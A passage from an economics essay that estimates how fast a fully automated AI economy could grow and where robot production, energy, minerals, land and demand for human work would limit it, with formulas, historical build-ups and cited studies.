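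In the second stage, robots build robots, and experience makes them cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three take 18 months in total, the three after that take nine months, and the whole process never exceeds six years however many doublings follow.

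Physical limits would end this well before the number of robots became infinite. Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the eventual top speed. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they take a doubling time of days or weeks as the upper bound on speed. The comparison shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but machines would also have to produce materials such as steel, which rats don't need.

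### Chips, permits, skills and scarce parts

Advanced chips are an obvious potential bottleneck, because the equipment that makes them is extremely complex and takes a long time to order and install. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital needed in the economy he models. If a company has to pay for chip-making equipment two years before it starts working, then at a growth rate of 0.79 a year the wait makes the equipment roughly e^1.58, or nearly five, times as expensive. Growth is still 0.46 a year in the harsher case where computing and robots both cost ten times as much.

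This answers the objection for an economy that is already growing steadily, but less fully for the start of the transition. Few companies supply the most advanced chip-making equipment, and more spending can't immediately add to them. Binder doubts that chips would delay the transition but has not studied the industry in detail.

Permit delays differ from construction time because a firm waiting for approval has not yet bought much steel. If approval takes two years, firms can apply two years ahead. But in an economy growing at 0.79 a year, they would have to apply for almost five times today's capacity, and few planning offices would routinely approve that. A refusal matters more than a delay. Binder points out that factories can move to a more willing state or country. This makes a permanent worldwide halt unlikely, but it doesn't help much in predicting growth in a country that refuses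 permits.

A missing skill can also stop a factory that has all the machines it needs. When the United States began its wartime aircraft programme, the industry had too few skilled people, facilities and tools (Air Force/Space Digest, 1965). AI should ease this problem, since a skill one system has learned can be copied to millions. But some manufacturing knowledge is unwritten and held by a few specialist firms, often abroad. Binder's model treats the United States as a closed economy and assumes it can make everything it now imports at home by the usual methods.

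Robot makers have similar problems today. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the parts for one humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000, so the parts alone cost at least as much as Binder's whole robot. Suppliers won't build large production lines while demand is low, and demand stays low while robots are expensive. A robot that was clearly worth buying would break this deadlock. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, in line with solar panels. A thousandfold increase in production, or about ten doublings, would then cut the cost of a humanoid from about $100,000 to about $10,000.

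Sector averages can hide a shortage of a single part. An economy has millions of products, so even when it is divided into 398 sectors, one sector may contain both ordinary gears and the precision gears in a robot's joints. Denain and Rivière (2026) examined robot parts one by one for Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The tightest limit is on precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the entire world supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number produced in 2025. Very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

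This limit is probably temporary, since making reducers requires neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chip-making. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume ordinary people run the factories. In Binder's model, the number of robots in use passes 20 million around the fourth year, which is near the optimistic end of Denain and Rivière's range.

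Binder's estimated rate doesn't fall when the data are more detailed. At emergency utilisation, it rises from 0.71 with 71 sectors to 0.79 with 398, because the finer tables let the modelled economy avoid products that need a lot of capital. This is reassuring about long-run costs, but it doesn't rule out a year or two of widespread delays caused by a shortage of one component, such as a gearbox.

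Some tasks might also stay with people. AI Frontiers argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one. This result follows from the earlier formula for free tasks, assuming full reallocation and σ = 0. Growing 20-fold would require nearly everyone to be willing and able to do the remaining work, so the real limit would be lower, but it would still allow several doublings.

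None of these objections shows that rapid growth is physically impossible, but the calculations can't establish that it will happen. When Vasco Grilo shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, he commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is.

### The fastest build-ups so far

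Individual industries have already grown at about the rate Binder calculates. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* reports that American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944. Brian Potter's *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* (2024) measures output by weight, to account for aircraft getting larger, and finds a 64-fold rise, which is a continuous growth rate of 0.83 a year for five years. Denain and Rivière collected other cases in which a war or other shock suddenly raised demand.

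| Build-up | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.7 times a year | 5 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 4.5 times a year | 6 months |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8 times a year | 8 months |
| American aircraft by weight, 1939–44 | 64 times in five years | 10 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.9 times a year | 13 months |
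| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.7 times a year | 16 months |
| All American manufacturing, 1938–43 | 3 times in five years | 38 months |

The last row is the closest to a whole economy, and it shows by far the slowest growth. Part of that growth was recovery from the Depression, when many factories stood idle. The aircraft industry could grow much faster because it took people and materials from the rest of the economy. Its airframe workforce rose from 59,000 in 1940 to 939,000 in 1943. The number of military aircraft rose by a similar factor, from about 6,000 in 1940 (General Aviation News, *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II*, 2020) to almost 85,000 in 1943.

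If every sector of an economy doubles at once, none can take workers from the others. Binder answers that robots would supply the labour, and that his equation already requires the economy to produce all the steel and machinery it uses. The wartime record supports him to the extent that a shortage of labour held other industries back. It also shows that such booms can be short. According to yearly figures in MiGFlug's *When America Built a Bomber Every Hour*, the number of aircraft grew by 81% in 1943 but only 13% in 1944, though the armed forces may have needed fewer extra planes by then.

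The best recent examples of fast industrial expansion are Chinese. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for an urgent project in China, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant can take as little as six to ten months. World production of four-legged robots, in which Chinese firms lead, has been doubling every ten months. Koetsier reports in *Agibot Shipped A Staggering 5,000 Humanoid Robots In The Last 3 Months* that Agibot, a Shanghai company, shipped as many humanoids in one quarter as in its previous three years, though from a very small base.

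Faster construction raises the steady growth rate only modestly. With a three-month delay for equipment, Binder's rate is 0.66 a year if factories take six months to build and 0.57 if they take two years. Construction speed matters much more at the beginning, when a rival could open its second or third generation of large robot factories before a country that needs two years has opened its first.

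## Energy, minerals and land

A factory still needs a site, ore and electricity, however fast machines can build it. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, writes that an economy with human-level AI could reproduce goods such as computers and robots, but not land, raw materials "and perhaps energy". He thinks computers and robots may become cheaper while energy, food and housing become more expensive relative to other goods.

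Nature limits production in several ways. Oil and ore are stocks that people deplete, starting with the cheapest deposits. Electricity is a flow, and sunlight and uranium could supply far more of it than people use today, but people would have to build the power stations and transmission lines. Land is a fixed factor, since production doesn't use it up and people can't make much more of it.

### Growth with a fixed factor

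Suppose machines do all the work. Let K stand for everything that investment can add to, including robots and computers, and let X be a fixed factor with a cost share of β. At σ = 1, output is

Y = A · K^(1−β) · X^β.

In steady growth K grows as fast as Y while X stays the same, so g = g_A + (1−β)g, which gives

g = g_A/β.

Zeira's model gives the same formula, with human labour as the fixed factor. If machines replace labour and the only fixed factor left is land, which accounts for 5% of costs, technology growth of 1% a year produces output growth of 20% a year.

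The economy may take a very long time to reach that rate. In Jones and Tonetti's example of a fully automated economy, with land added, growth starts at just under 4% and takes about 86 years to reach 10% if people invest 20% of output. If they invest 60%, growth starts at 19%. Land is the same in both cases, so for most of a century the investment rate matters much more than the fixed supply of land.

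The picture changes if σ is below 1. Output then has a ceiling, which follows from the formula for free tasks. Everything except the fixed factor can become unlimited, and output still cannot exceed

(1/β)^(σ/(1−σ))

times its starting level.

| Cost share of the fixed factor | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
| 10% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

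People would notice the economy approaching this ceiling, because the owners of the fixed factor would receive a growing share of income. At σ = 0.5, their share rises in proportion to output, from 5% to 10% when the economy doubles and to 50% when it has grown tenfold. At σ = 0.3, one doubling of output raises their share from 5% to 25%.

The ceiling assumes that nobody finds ways to get more from the factor. If each hectare becomes as useful as 1.02 hectares were a year earlier, the ceiling rises by 2% a year, and the economy can keep growing at that rate after reaching it. The American economy produces about ten times as much as it did in the late 1940s on the same land. With a land share of 5% and σ = 0.3, that would have been impossible without fertilisers, tall buildings and other ways of getting more from a hectare. Either land-saving technology has advanced quickly or σ is well above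 0.3, and we can't tell which from total output alone.

### Stocks that run down

Economists worked out the theory of exhaustible resources in the early 1970s, when many people feared that the world would soon run out of them. In 1974, Robert Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, and the team of Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal each published a paper on whether a finite stock of a resource such as oil could support production forever.

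Whether a finite resource limits growth again depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), here between the resource and capital. With σ above 1, an economy can do without the resource. With σ below 1, a barrel of oil can yield only so much output however many machines use it, so a finite stock yields a finite total output. Without better technology, production must then eventually shrink towards zero.

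At σ = 1, production always needs some of the resource, but the amount can keep shrinking. Solow showed that a constant population with no technological progress could keep its consumption steady forever if the exponent on capital is larger than the exponent on the resource. Dasgupta and Heal found that a society that discounts the future would instead consume more at first and leave later generations poorer. Stiglitz added technological progress and showed that consumption per person can keep rising if progress is fast enough to make up for the dwindling resource and the growing population.

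In a fully automated economy, depletion subtracts surprisingly little at σ = 1. If the use of a resource with cost share β falls by a fraction b each year, steady growth is

g = g_A/β − b.

With technology growth of 1%, a share of 5% and use falling by 2% a year, growth is 18% instead of 20%.

William Nordhaus estimated the cost for an ordinary economy in *Lethal Model 2* (1992), his reply to a new edition of the *Limits to Growth* forecasts. He put the combined drag from scarce resources and pollution at about 0.3 percentage points a year up to the middle of this century, with energy as the largest part. A simple calculation gives a similar number. Compared with an economy whose resources keep pace with its population, growth per person is lower by

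[(land share + energy share) × population growth + energy share × b] / (1 − capital share).

Dividing by 1 − capital share accounts for the investment that a poorer economy can't afford. If land and energy each make up 10% of costs, capital makes up 20%, population grows by 1% a year and energy use falls by 0.5% a year, the drag on growth is 0.31 percentage points.

The loss is this small because population grows slowly. If machines doubled every year while the supply of a resource that accounts for a tenth of costs stayed fixed, output would grow by 87% in the first year instead of 100%. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) were below 1, the loss would increase each year as the resource's share of costs rose.

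In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson estimated that σ for energy is very low in the short run, meaning that American firms can hardly replace energy with labour or capital from one year to the next. They also found that energy-saving technology began to improve much faster after the oil price shocks of the 1970s. The United States now produces about 60% more output than in 2000 with about the same amount of energy. Part of the saving came from a shift towards services and imports, but over decades energy has constrained output only weakly. An economy that doubled every year would have much less time to adapt, so the low short-run σ may be more relevant for the first few doublings.

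### Metals and ore

Binder's initial estimate of the Von Neumann growth rate assumed that mining stays as easy as it is today. To test this assumption, *The AI Industrial Explosion* recalculates the rate with more equipment needed to extract each tonne or barrel. The rates below are for plants running around the clock, for which the initial estimate is 0.79 a year.

| Equipment needed per unit extracted | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | Iron, gold, silver and other ores | Oil and gas | All mining |
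|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 5 times | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

Metals barely matter in these results. Copper probably has the tightest supply of the common metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would mean mining roughly as much copper as has ever been mined. The average ore grade has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today, and halving the grade doubles the rock a mine must process per tonne of copper. Binder estimates that mines in an economy ten times today's size would dig ore with about 0.15% copper, using 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of metal.

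The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that scarce metals occur either in distinct ore minerals or as stray atoms inside ordinary rock, with little in between. For copper, the boundary is thought to lie near a grade of 0.1% copper. Costs would jump below it, because getting copper out of ordinary rock could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as getting it from ore minerals. Most users would presumably switch to aluminium, which is extremely abundant, before copper had to come from ordinary rock. An aluminium cable needs about 60% more cross-sectional area than a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much.

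Binder expects the equipment needed per tonne to double or triple for copper and similar metals over the first several doublings, and to rise by half for iron. Together these increases lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. One reason is that mining is a small industry, at about 1% of output according to AI Frontiers.

This is convincing for bulk metals but less so for rare ones. In a tenfold economy, mining dysprosium (for strong magnets) or iridium (for some of the equipment that makes hydrogen) would take about seven times as much equipment per tonne. Both have substitutes, but worse ones. Ferrite magnets, for example, store about a tenth as much magnetic energy as the best rare-earth magnets. The calculation also includes the cost of mining poorer deposits but not the time it takes to open a mine, which is often more than a decade from discovery to production. Robots could speed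 up the digging, but much of the wait is for exploration and permits.

### Oil

Oil is different because people burn most of it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the world has extracted 1,572 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Roughly 500 billion of the barrels already used went into building today's capital, for example by powering construction and making steel and cement.

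Quadrupling the capital stock would require building three more stocks like today's. With past methods, that would take 1,500 billion barrels of oil, which is all that remains, and leave none for cars, aircraft and plastics during the build-up. With those uses included, the first doubling alone takes 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, so Binder puts the practical limit nearer to a doubling than to a quadrupling. Oil shale might add another trillion barrels at very high cost.

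Natural gas would last much longer than oil, since people have used only 16% of recoverable gas, compared with 51% of recoverable oil. Gas supply would become a serious constraint when the economy is eight to ten times its present size. Coal could support many more doublings of the economy, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

Some sceptics think resource limits rule out explosive growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that the world lacks enough resources "of the kind that we are currently using" to produce 30 times today's GDP. This is true of oil by a wide margin, but probably false of iron and aluminium. The argument is also limited to resources in current use, and a growing economy can switch to others. How much the objection matters therefore depends on how much slower the economy would grow with those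 substitutes.

### Electricity and the wait for it

At present, getting electricity to a new site can take longer than building the site. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks American power projects that are waiting to connect to the grid. At the end of 2023, the queue held about 2,600 gigawatts of generation and storage, twice the capacity of all existing American power plants. The typical project completed that year took nearly five years to go from connection request to commercial operation, compared with less than two years for projects completed in 2008. Of the capacity that joined the queue between 2000 and 2018, developers had built only 14% by the end of 2023.

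Large electricity users can avoid some of the wait by installing their own gas turbines, but demand for these was so high in 2025 that the main turbine makers were quoting deliveries several years ahead. A solar farm takes a year or two to build once it has permission and a connection. A nuclear plant takes five or six years in China and has recently taken well over ten in the United States and western Europe.

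These delays are a serious problem for AI companies, but the power involved is small compared with what an industrial explosion would need. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use 945 by 2030. Doubling the world's electricity supply would take roughly 31,000 more terawatt-hours a year.

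AI Frontiers projects that electricity generation will double about four years after general AI arrives and double again two years later. The first doubling has a near precedent in China, which doubled its generation between 2002 and 2007, mostly by building coal plants with human workers. The world's solar generation doubled in the three years to 2024 but still supplied only about 7% of electricity. No large country has doubled its whole supply in two years, so the second doubling depends on robots doing most of the building.

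Much of the American queue for grid connections is due to studies, disputes over who pays for new lines, and speculative applications for projects that nobody will build. More robots would not shorten this part of the queue. AI could shorten it by speeding up the studies, which are cognitive work, but it cannot remove local opposition to power lines through analysis.

### How fast an electrified economy could grow

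Replacing oil, gas and coal makes a machine economy grow more slowly because solar panels, batteries and reactors require a lot of capital per unit of energy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models replacing all fossil fuel with electricity, which raises electricity demand by 42%, and uses a single source to supply the whole grid in each scenario. Its growth rates assume that plants run around the clock and leave out construction delays.

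| Energy supply | Growth rate at 2023 costs | At projected 2030 costs | Doubling time at 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 17 months |

Fossil fuels give 0.79, or 0.58 if oil and gas extraction needs five times as much equipment. Those running a machine economy would therefore have an incentive to burn fossil fuels for as long as they could, especially if they were rivals in an arms race.

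The solar figure with batteries is probably too high, since four hours of storage doesn't last through the night. Wind doesn't blow all the time either, and that row includes no storage. Nuclear power needs no batteries but is affected more by delays. With a rate of 0.50 and an average delay of two and a half years on all capital, the formula for delays gives growth of 0.26, a doubling in 2.7 years. Only the power plants would take that long, so the true figure lies between 0.26 and 0.50. AI Frontiers estimates that the doubling time of an electrified economy, with delays included, is closer to two years than to one.

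Binder's fourth instalment examines energy by calculating payback times. A sector's payback time is how long it takes to produce enough of its own output to replace its equipment, counting what all its suppliers use. An economy's growth rate cannot exceed 1 divided by the longest payback time among the sectors it needs. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, electricity generation has a payback time of about a month with today's mix of fuels, but nearly 19 months if all of it comes from solar panels. Iron and steel take under three weeks. An economy without canteens and other provisions for human workers could grow at 1.15 a year on today's energy mix but only 0.48 on solar power, because electricity would then be the limiting sector.

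Binder thinks engineers could remove it. Most of the material in a solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years of weather, which is unnecessary if the economy doubles every few months and each panel only has to last until much larger replacements arrive. He sketches a panel made of thin plastic film, designed to last one year and stapled to the ground. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, it would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. Even after he includes the factories and some transport delays, the energy system could double in ten days to a month.

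This calculation is a useful check on claims that physics forbids fast growth in energy supply, but it is far from a forecast. The panels use perovskite tandem cells, which nobody yet produces on a large scale. A catalyst in the batteries would have to last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The factory sizes are estimates from an AI model. Binder suspects that robots, vehicles and chips would be harder to speed up because they have longer supply chains. If energy were free, his economy's limit would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year.

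### England's escape from land

The fixed supply of land once held back England's economy. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated how much English output depended on land between 1250 and 1870, and found that this dependence fell by almost half in the last century of that period.

England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially because each remaining worker had more land to work with. The population then recovered, and by 1630 both population and wages were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, so productivity can hardly have changed in between. The size of the wage rise after the Black Death of 1348 implies that a 1% increase in land would have raised output by about 0.54%.

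For the years from 1760 on, Bouscasse and colleagues also had data on land rents and the capital stock. Population and capital were growing rapidly. If land had remained as important as before, rents would have risen in proportion to total output, but they rose only modestly. Land must therefore have become less important, and 1% more land would have raised output by only 0.29% by 1860. In their model, doubling the workforce would have cut wages by 38% in the earlier economy and by 27% in that of 1860, even after investment had adjusted.

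They attribute the change to coal and steam. Before then, people got most of their energy from land, as firewood, fodder for horses and oxen, and food for workers. Coal mines take up very little land, and much of the growth of the Industrial Revolution came from this reduced dependence on land rather than from faster productivity growth. To explain the figures, productivity would have to grow by 16% a decade after 1800 if land remained as important as ever, but only by 5% if its importance could fall.

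The English case supports the idea that technology can free an economy from a fixed factor, and that growth then speeds up a lot. But the change took a hundred years, and England replaced the fixed factor with a stock that runs down, so the solution lasted two centuries and could not be permanent.

Korinek describes the Industrial Revolution as moving the bottleneck from land to labour. If machines replace labour, the bottleneck could move back to land, though land would at first limit growth much less than it did in 1750. A return to solar power would also make energy depend on land again, but a solar farm yields at least ten times as much energy per hectare as a wood does. Binder's film panels would deliver about 40 watts per square metre on average in a sunny place, so supplying the roughly 18 terawatts the world uses today would take about 450,000 square kilometres of them, the area of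 Sweden. Real solar farms have gaps between the rows and less efficient panels, so they would need several times as much land.

### What land costs today

Ákos Valentinyi and Berthold Herrendorf (2008) estimated that land receives about 5% of American income. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.54 for old England because, as Bouscasse and colleagues point out, land's share of income is lower than the effect of extra land on output if land and labour are complements. But land's importance has clearly fallen a lot since then.

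Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger (2017) collected house prices for 14 rich countries from 1870 on and found that rising land prices account for about 80% of the increase in real house prices since the Second World War. A bigger house can't easily replace a site near work and friends, so this is the kind of land for which the elasticity of substitution (σ) is most likely to be below 1. If AI made people much richer, they would probably bid up the price of good locations further.

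Building restrictions cause some of this scarcity. Joseph Gyourko and Jacob Krimmel (2021) compared what American builders pay for a plot with permission for a house and what homeowners pay for a slightly larger garden. Without restrictions, a square metre should cost about the same in both cases. In the San Francisco area, plots with permission cost about $400,000 more per quarter-acre, which is in effect the price of the permission. A government could end this shortage by changing the law, but investment alone could not.

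Zoning affects an industrial explosion much less than it affects housing, because factories can move to places that allow them. Homes, and services that have to be close to customers, will reach the legal limits on land use long before the physical ones.

### The distance to the physical limits

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu accept that limited resources must eventually stop growth, but ask whether this would happen soon enough to prevent explosive growth. They estimate that 44,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, compared with energy use of about 40 terawatts, and conclude that energy use could grow by three orders of magnitude. Cities and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so built-up land could grow by almost two orders of magnitude. They argue that the economy could grow about a hundredfold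 even with no gains in efficiency, which would be enough for explosive growth if full automation takes 20 years or less.

Their figure for energy use is about twice the usual estimate, so on that point they are too cautious. But most sunlight falls on the sea, and panels convert only a fraction of what falls on land. If Binder's panels covered all the land on Earth, they would supply about 6,000 terawatts, or 300 times present use. Covering a tenth of the land would supply 30 times present use, and even that would change the planet enormously. Most habitable land that isn't built up is farms and forests, and people would want to keep much of it.

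Materials could run short earlier. Building around 100 terawatts of Binder's panels would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, but seawater contains plenty of iodine, and he thinks a design without caesium should be possible. Tin would become scarce at about 1,000 terawatts.

Waste heat sets another limit. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and if it comes from fossil fuels, fission or fusion, it adds to what the Earth receives from the Sun. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* extrapolates energy use at its present growth rate, from 20 terawatts today to 200 in 2125 and 2,000 in 2225. Spread over the Earth's surface, 2,000 terawatts is 3.9 watts per square metre. That is about the same as the extra heating from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which climate scientists expect to warm the planet by roughly 3°C. Solar power largely avoids the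 problem because it uses energy that would have reached the Earth anyway, although dark panels absorb somewhat more of it than the pale desert they cover.

The faster an economy grows, the sooner it would reach these limits. The table assumes that energy and land use grow at the same rate as output.

| Limit | Room for growth | At 3% a year | At 20% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
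| Solar panels on a tenth of all land | 30 times | 115 years | 19 years | 5 years |
| Building on all habitable land | 67 times | 142 years | 23 years | 6 years |
| Waste heat equal to a doubling of carbon dioxide | 100 times | 156 years | 25 years | 7 years |
| Solar panels on all land | 300 times | 193 years | 31 years | 8 years |

None of these limits would bind this century at ordinary rates of growth, but most would bind within about a generation if the economy grew 20% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu are therefore right that physical limits are too distant to prevent explosive growth from starting, but the limits are close enough to end it this century. By the time it ended, the economy would be dozens of times its present size. AI Frontiers estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, even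 without the new goods and services that cheap production would make affordable. All of these limits would allow a tenfold rise in output.

Costs would also rise well before the economy reached any limit, because people use the best sites first and object more to each further loss of countryside. If σ for land is 0.5, the economy would reach the ceiling of 20 times before any of the limits in the table, and at σ = 0.3 it couldn't quadruple without better ways of using land. Erdil and Besiroglu leave this out when they compare total quantities, although they mention that capital and land might be strong complements.

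They also make a purely historical estimate. Growth has accelerated by about one and a half orders of magnitude since the beginning of agriculture, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population growth stopped keeping up with output. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth accelerates by a further factor of ten, but this figure has little weight either way because it rests on a single past case. They settle on a much lower probability for two reasons. Explosive growth in their model requires an exponent of only about 0.68 on the inputs that investment can increase, well below what existing evidence suggests, and a growing stock of digital workers could still produce explosive growth for some time even if a bottleneck appeared.

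Better efficiency would postpone the limits, but by much less in a fast-growing economy. If energy use per unit of output fell by 2% a year, an economy growing at 3% would take about 490 years instead of 156 to multiply its energy use by a hundred. In an economy growing at 20%, the same improvement would delay that increase by only three years.

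## Demand for human work and for new goods

Even with plenty of energy and land, growth could slow because of what people want to buy. If machines could do all the work, people might still want a human nurse, and they might have little use for a tenth car. Such preferences could hold down measured GDP, welfare or the physical quantity of goods, and a limit on one doesn't necessarily limit the others.

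### Goods that need a person

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that buyers value partly because a person helps to provide them. In a 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he says most relational work would be one part of an ordinary job, which makes ballerinas the wrong example to start from. Doctors, for example, fill in insurance forms and phone pharmacies as well as talking to patients. A doctor's job would be relational if patients would pay extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis and support them, even if software did everything else.

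Better robots would not remove this bottleneck, because buyers want a person to do the work. In the task models, by contrast, people keep a task because machines can't do it or cost more. The supply of individual attention is also limited, since the average person can't receive more hours of it than the average person gives. If a tenth of working hours goes to such services today, they can grow tenfold at most without longer hours or more workers, however rich people become. A concert for 10,000 people serves far more people per hour of work, but the audience gets less personal contact.

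To test the preference for human work, Imas asked people how much of their own money they would pay for an art print. He told some that a person had made it and others that AI had, and he varied whether it was the only copy or one of 500. People valued the unique human-made print much more than the unique AI-made one. Having 500 copies greatly reduced what people would pay for the human-made print but didn't change what they would pay for the AI-made one. Imas thinks buyers pay for a connection with one artist and already regard AI art as a commodity. A wish for rarity alone doesn't explain the result, because it should have made people willing to pay more for the unique AI print too.

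Art is a favourable case, though, because buyers have always cared who made it. They might not pay extra for a human to prepare their tax return. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026), an essay by Imas, discusses a more ordinary product, Starbucks coffee. Machines have been able to make it for years, and the company automated more and more of the work to increase its thin profit margins. In 2025 its management decided it had cut staff too far and began adding baristas. This suggests that customers value human service, but they may have wanted shorter queues more than human contact.

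Some goods are valuable mainly because other people don't have them. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods in the 1970s. A theatre has a fixed number of front-row seats, so if everyone's income doubles, the price of those seats may double while the same people sit in them. Spending on positional goods can therefore rise indefinitely without making people better off on average.

### Which way spending would move

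Suppose the output of automated goods grows by 30% a year and that of human-provided goods by 0.5%. GDP growth is the average of these two rates, weighted by each category's share of spending. GDP therefore grows by about 15% a year if half of spending goes to human-provided goods, and by about 3.5% if nine-tenths does. The same economy might move from the first case to the second within a few years.

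The change in spending shares depends on σ, which here is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of goods. In the table, spending is initially split equally between them. The results shown are for ten years later, when the quantity of automated goods has grown almost 14-fold.

| σ | Share of spending on human-provided goods | Growth of GDP at that point | GDP (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
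| 0.5 | 93% | 2.6% | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 70% | 9.3% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 15% | 3.8 |
| 1.5 | 30% | 21% | 5.0 |

When σ is 0.5, physical output rises rapidly, but growth in GDP and welfare slows because people have little use for more automated goods. As in Baumol's model, moving workers into the slow sector would only delay the slowdown.

These calculations leave out the effect of rising income, which could matter more than σ. *Structural Change with Long-Run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) found that income effects account for over three-quarters of the historical shift between agriculture, manufacturing and services. Services gained mainly because people buy relatively more of them as they get richer. However, services include streaming and cloud computing as well as nursing, so the finding doesn't establish that richer people will spend a larger share of their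 money on work done by people.

Diane Coyle points out in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) that electricity generation is only about 2% of British GDP and printing 0.5%, although the economy could not do without either. An hour of good reading light took three hours of work to buy in the mid-19th century and less than half a second of work by the late 20th. Coyle predicts that AI's share of GDP will shrink in the same way and that value will shift to human relationships. Her examples support the first prediction better than the second, because much of the money people saved on light went to other things that use electricity, such as washing machines and computers.

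Philip Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, makes a similar point in the Patel interview. He imagines a Mongolian of the distant past trying to predict the effects of automation. If the only goods were horses, yurts, yogurt and singers, people would soon have enough of the first three and would spend the rest of their money on singers. But people invented an enormous range of other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Trammell thinks this will most likely continue, though it could go either way.

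Computing may be an early test. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, asks whether demand for computation will grow fast enough to make up for its falling price. If it does, computing's share of the economy will grow. Otherwise, much of the money invested in data centres will be lost. Quiggin currently finds the second outcome slightly more plausible, citing signs that spending on AI output has levelled off. But Patel notes that renting an H100, an older AI chip, costs more than it did three years ago because better models have made computing power more valuable.

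None of this measures how people would spend money in a fully automated economy. Even advanced products today contain a lot of human work. Trammell says about half the value of American computers and electronics goes to labour, counting everyone in the supply chain. Imas complains that economists don't know the relevant elasticities and calls for a "Manhattan Project for data". He proposes offering people versions of the same service in which a person does all, some or none of the tasks, and measuring what they would pay for each.

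Even if people pay more for human work at today's prices, they may not do so when the automated version is much cheaper. Someone might pay $50 for a human tutor when software costs $30 but choose the software when it is free. Experiments would therefore have to vary the price of the automated version over a wide range. They can't easily test how people would spend if they were ten times as rich, so a study of how lottery winners change their spending would be a useful addition. Researchers would also have to repeat these studies as AI improves, since people who grow up with AI therapists may not see human ones as better.

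Rich people's behaviour gives partial and mixed evidence about future demand for human work. Patel observes that Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Meta, hires martial-arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares while the company builds data centres. Over a long enough period, people who never tire of machine-made goods or of getting richer will save more than everyone else and end up with most of the wealth. Trammell expects their preferences to then dominate total spending. Heirs and charitable foundations have usually dispersed such fortunes in the past, so this process may take a very long time unless people live much longer.

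### New goods after full automation

Measured GDP growth can be slow even when no human work is needed. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, gives an example in which machines make everything and the quantity of every existing good rises rapidly, yet GDP grows by only 1.5% a year.

People in his example care about two goods. Their welfare can be written as

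u = ln x₁ + x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of good 1 and good 2 per person. Another unit of good 1 is worth 1/x₁, so its value falls as people get more of it. Another unit of good 2 is always worth 1. At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows slowly until x₁ reaches 1. A technological advance then automates all production and also makes good 2 possible.

| Period | Productivity growth, good 1 | Productivity growth, good 2 | What people buy | GDP growth |
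|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advance | 2% | Not yet invented | Good 1, rising to 1 unit | 2% |
| Next 14 years | 30% | 30% | 1 unit of good 1; good 2 rises from 0 to 66 units | 30% |
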